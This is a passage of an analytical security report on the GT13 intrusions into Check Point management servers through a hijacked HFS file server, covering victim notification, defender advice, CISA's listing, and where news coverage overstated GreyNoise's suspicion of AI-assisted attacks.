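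Victims' logs could settle much of this. Suppose the wholesaler in Lyon installed the July update on 1 November and then searched its audit log for administrator logins that used an application token. An unexplained login on 10 July would point to an attack before the fix existed, while one on 15 September would point to an attack that the update would have stopped. If the first such login was on 20 October but the attacker's private key had been on the server since August, GT13 probably entered by another route. The dates would be reliable only if the intruder had not altered the logs.

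Neither company has published such dates for any victim or reported which updates the 24 servers had in October. Check Point may be able to find out, because customers who discover an intruder are likely to ask its support staff for help.

### Notifying the victims

GreyNoise says it notified many of the organizations whose addresses appeared in the 26 October files, directly or through government partners. When it published the post, it was still sharing information with governments and with CERTs, the teams that coordinate responses to computer attacks, often for a whole country.

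Governments can help deliver warnings because an internet address may identify a connection but not who is using it. If GreyNoise had an address in Lyon that belonged to a telephone company, it might not know which customer was using it, but the French response team could ask the company to pass on a warning.

GreyNoise doesn't say when it sent the first warnings or how many victims it had yet to reach. Four weeks passed between the failed task and the post. An owner who has heard nothing can't assume their server is safe, since the count of 22 organizations is a minimum.

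### Advice to owners of management servers

The published advice is much the same as in July. ThreatRoundup tells administrators to install the fix for the SmartConsole flaw, keep the Trusted Clients list short and make sure nobody can reach the management server from the internet. It then tells them to search the audit logs for tasks, policy changes and certificate operations that nobody scheduled. If they find any, it advises them to treat all their firewalls as compromised, replace administrators' credentials and certificates, and call Check Point.

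KBY Technologies advises first checking whether the server was ever exposed to the internet, and tells owners of such servers that the matter is "worth an hour of your time". An hour may be enough to check the settings and version number, but searching several months of logs for an intruder with valid administrator rights will probably take much longer. Installing the update does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

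Owners who install only the July fix will remain vulnerable to the flaws that Check Point repaired in September, so they need a current release whichever flaw GT13 used. If the intruder has copied the certificate authority's signing key, owners also need to replace the authority.

GreyNoise published a list of traces to search for, but several are of limited use to Check Point customers. The label with the word "research", for example, appeared in GT13's requests to the hijacked file server, so a management server's logs may not contain it even if GT13 broke in. ThreatRoundup still includes it among the traces for defenders. GreyNoise notes that another trace, a fingerprint of the attacker's login software, is common and helps only alongside other evidence.

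The private key that GT13 left on all 24 servers may be a better lead. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar key file on a management server has reason to investigate, whatever address the attacker used. Not finding one would prove little, because GT13 could have deleted the key after the files arrived.

### CISA's listing of the relay server's flaw

CISA added CVE-2026-61500, the flaw GT13 used to take over the file server, to the KEV catalog on 30 November. US federal civilian agencies had until 3 December to fix it. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) calls this deadline unusually short. A flaw in TYPO3, a program for managing websites, entered the catalog the same day with a deadline of 14 December.

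The listing came a week after GreyNoise's post, but nothing published shows that the post prompted it. CISA gave no details of the attacks, according to Nexo Causal's *CISA manda agências federais corrigirem servidor Rejetto HFS* (2026), a Brazilian article based on BleepingComputer's report. VulnCheck had also seen activity targeting the flaw in early October. CISA had already listed the SmartConsole flaw in July, so the new entry concerned only GT13's relay.

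Fixing more of these file servers would leave attackers with fewer relays to hijack. Nexo Causal reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, counted more than 900 HFS servers online, including 205 in China and 121 in the United States. Some may be decoys or already have the fix. Individuals and small organizations run many HFS servers, and CISA's deadline does not apply to them.

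ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Two Days to Fix the HFS Bug Behind GT13* (2026) advises anyone who set up HFS years ago and forgot about it to switch it off. Even if such a server holds nothing worth stealing, an attacker can use it to reach other organizations.

### Where news reports departed from GreyNoise's account

Several news reports made the AI claim sound more certain than it was. The Hacker News put "suspected" in its headline but stated as fact in its first sentence that the attacker used AI-driven tools, then later in the article described the AI use as suspected again. Paganini wrote "AI-Assisted Hackers" in the headline but "likely AI-assisted" in the description. Jones used no qualifier in the headline or first sentence, and Arghire used none in the headline.

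Antipov's article notes the lack of direct proof, but its Russian headline suggests that the intruders may no longer have been people, even though GreyNoise had seen what looked like a person typing. Faisal also began by presenting "AI-assisted hackers" as fact, then explained further down that the assessment was unconfirmed. The headlines alone gave a stronger claim than GreyNoise had made.

Other differences concern the break-ins and the attacker:

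| News report | GreyNoise's account |
|---|---|
| Jones: the attacker used flaws in products such as Citrix NetScaler and Ivanti to get in | GT13 probed these products from inside Victim A's network |
| ThreatRoundup, 1 December: the HFS flaw was a "stepping stone into" the management servers | GT13 already had access to the management servers |
| Faisal: "months of quiet access" | The date of the first access is unknown |
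| Faisal: GreyNoise says the operation resembles cyberespionage | GreyNoise has too little information to judge the motive |
| Nexo Causal's headline: a group linked to China exploited the HFS flaw | GreyNoise does not link GT13 to any country |

The first two differences could mislead administrators. Someone who read Jones might check the company's Citrix and Ivanti systems, find them up to date and conclude that GT13 could not have entered. The phrase "stepping stone into" could also reassure a company that has never used HFS. So could the headline of The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026), although the article's description says more accurately that the HFS server supported the attacks. GT13's victims did not need to be running HFS, because the relay belonged to someone else.

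"Stepping stone" is partly right, because GT13 did send traffic through the relay to Victim A after 20 October. ThreatRoundup calls the file server a relay later in the same article. KBY Technologies described it more clearly as "a convenient hop, not the way in".

The reports also differ on which Citrix flaw GT13 tried. Jones identifies it as CVE-2025-5777, while The Hacker News identifies it as CVE-2023-4966. GT13 may have tried both, but the text of GreyNoise's post names only the product.

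The China headline seems to combine two observations. Nexo Causal reports that VulnCheck saw scans for the HFS flaw from a China Telecom address, and that GT13 exploited the same flaw. The article gives no evidence that the same people did both. The address is also weak evidence of the nationality of whoever ran the scans, since attackers can work through hijacked machines in other countries, as GT13 did.

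The post does not support the claims that GT13 had access for months or that its motive was espionage, though both could be true. Faisal's claims may have come from another source, such as an interview.

### The separate attacks on gateways in Israel

Another group of attacks on Check Point products began while GreyNoise was still watching GT13. IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Check Point Research, which dates the first wave to 30 October. The attackers broke into gateways at Israeli organizations through the Mobile Access portal, a web page where staff log in to company systems remotely. A security fix had been available for about a week, but the victims had not installed it.

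The attackers gained full control of the gateways and installed a backdoor designed for Check Point machines. They then moved to a server that ran VMware ESXi, software that hosts many virtual machines on one computer. There they used a wiper, a program that destroys data, and left a political message.

The attacks differ from GT13's. The Israeli victims lost control of gateways, while GT13 worked through management servers. GreyNoise does not list Israel among the places where GT13's victims had assets, and it reports no destruction of data. The flaws and tools in the two accounts also differ.

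Faisal writes that GreyNoise considers GT13 distinct from the gateway attacks. The GT13 post doesn't discuss the gateway attacks, and nothing in either account connects the two. They overlapped by a few days, but this is weak evidence of a link because many attackers were targeting Check Point products that autumn.

It is also unclear who attacked the Israeli organizations. As with GT13, the tools are not enough to identify the attacker. According to IntelFusions, they overlap with malware that researchers had tied to a Chinese espionage group, but destroying data in Israel doesn't fit that group's usual aims.

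Check Point published far more about these attacks than about GT13. Its researchers examined traces on the gateways and could describe how the attackers got in, the backdoor and the damage. A similar examination of a few of the management servers GT13 broke into might show how it first entered them.

### Official statements about AI-assisted attacks

In late November and early December several governments publicly linked attacks to AI. Security Affairs, the site that published Paganini's article, reported that Switzerland had confirmed the first attacks by AI agents on organizations there. On 1 December the Canadian government said it had detected unauthorized activity on its networks that appeared to involve AI tools, according to a short item in Nexo Causal. The same day ThreatRoundup reported that Britain's prime minister had described an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions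 as AI-enabled.

No source found so far links any of these attacks to GT13. GreyNoise's list of places where victims had assets includes the United Kingdom but not Switzerland or Canada. The statements make it more credible that attackers in general use AI, but they provide no evidence about who or what typed GT13's commands.
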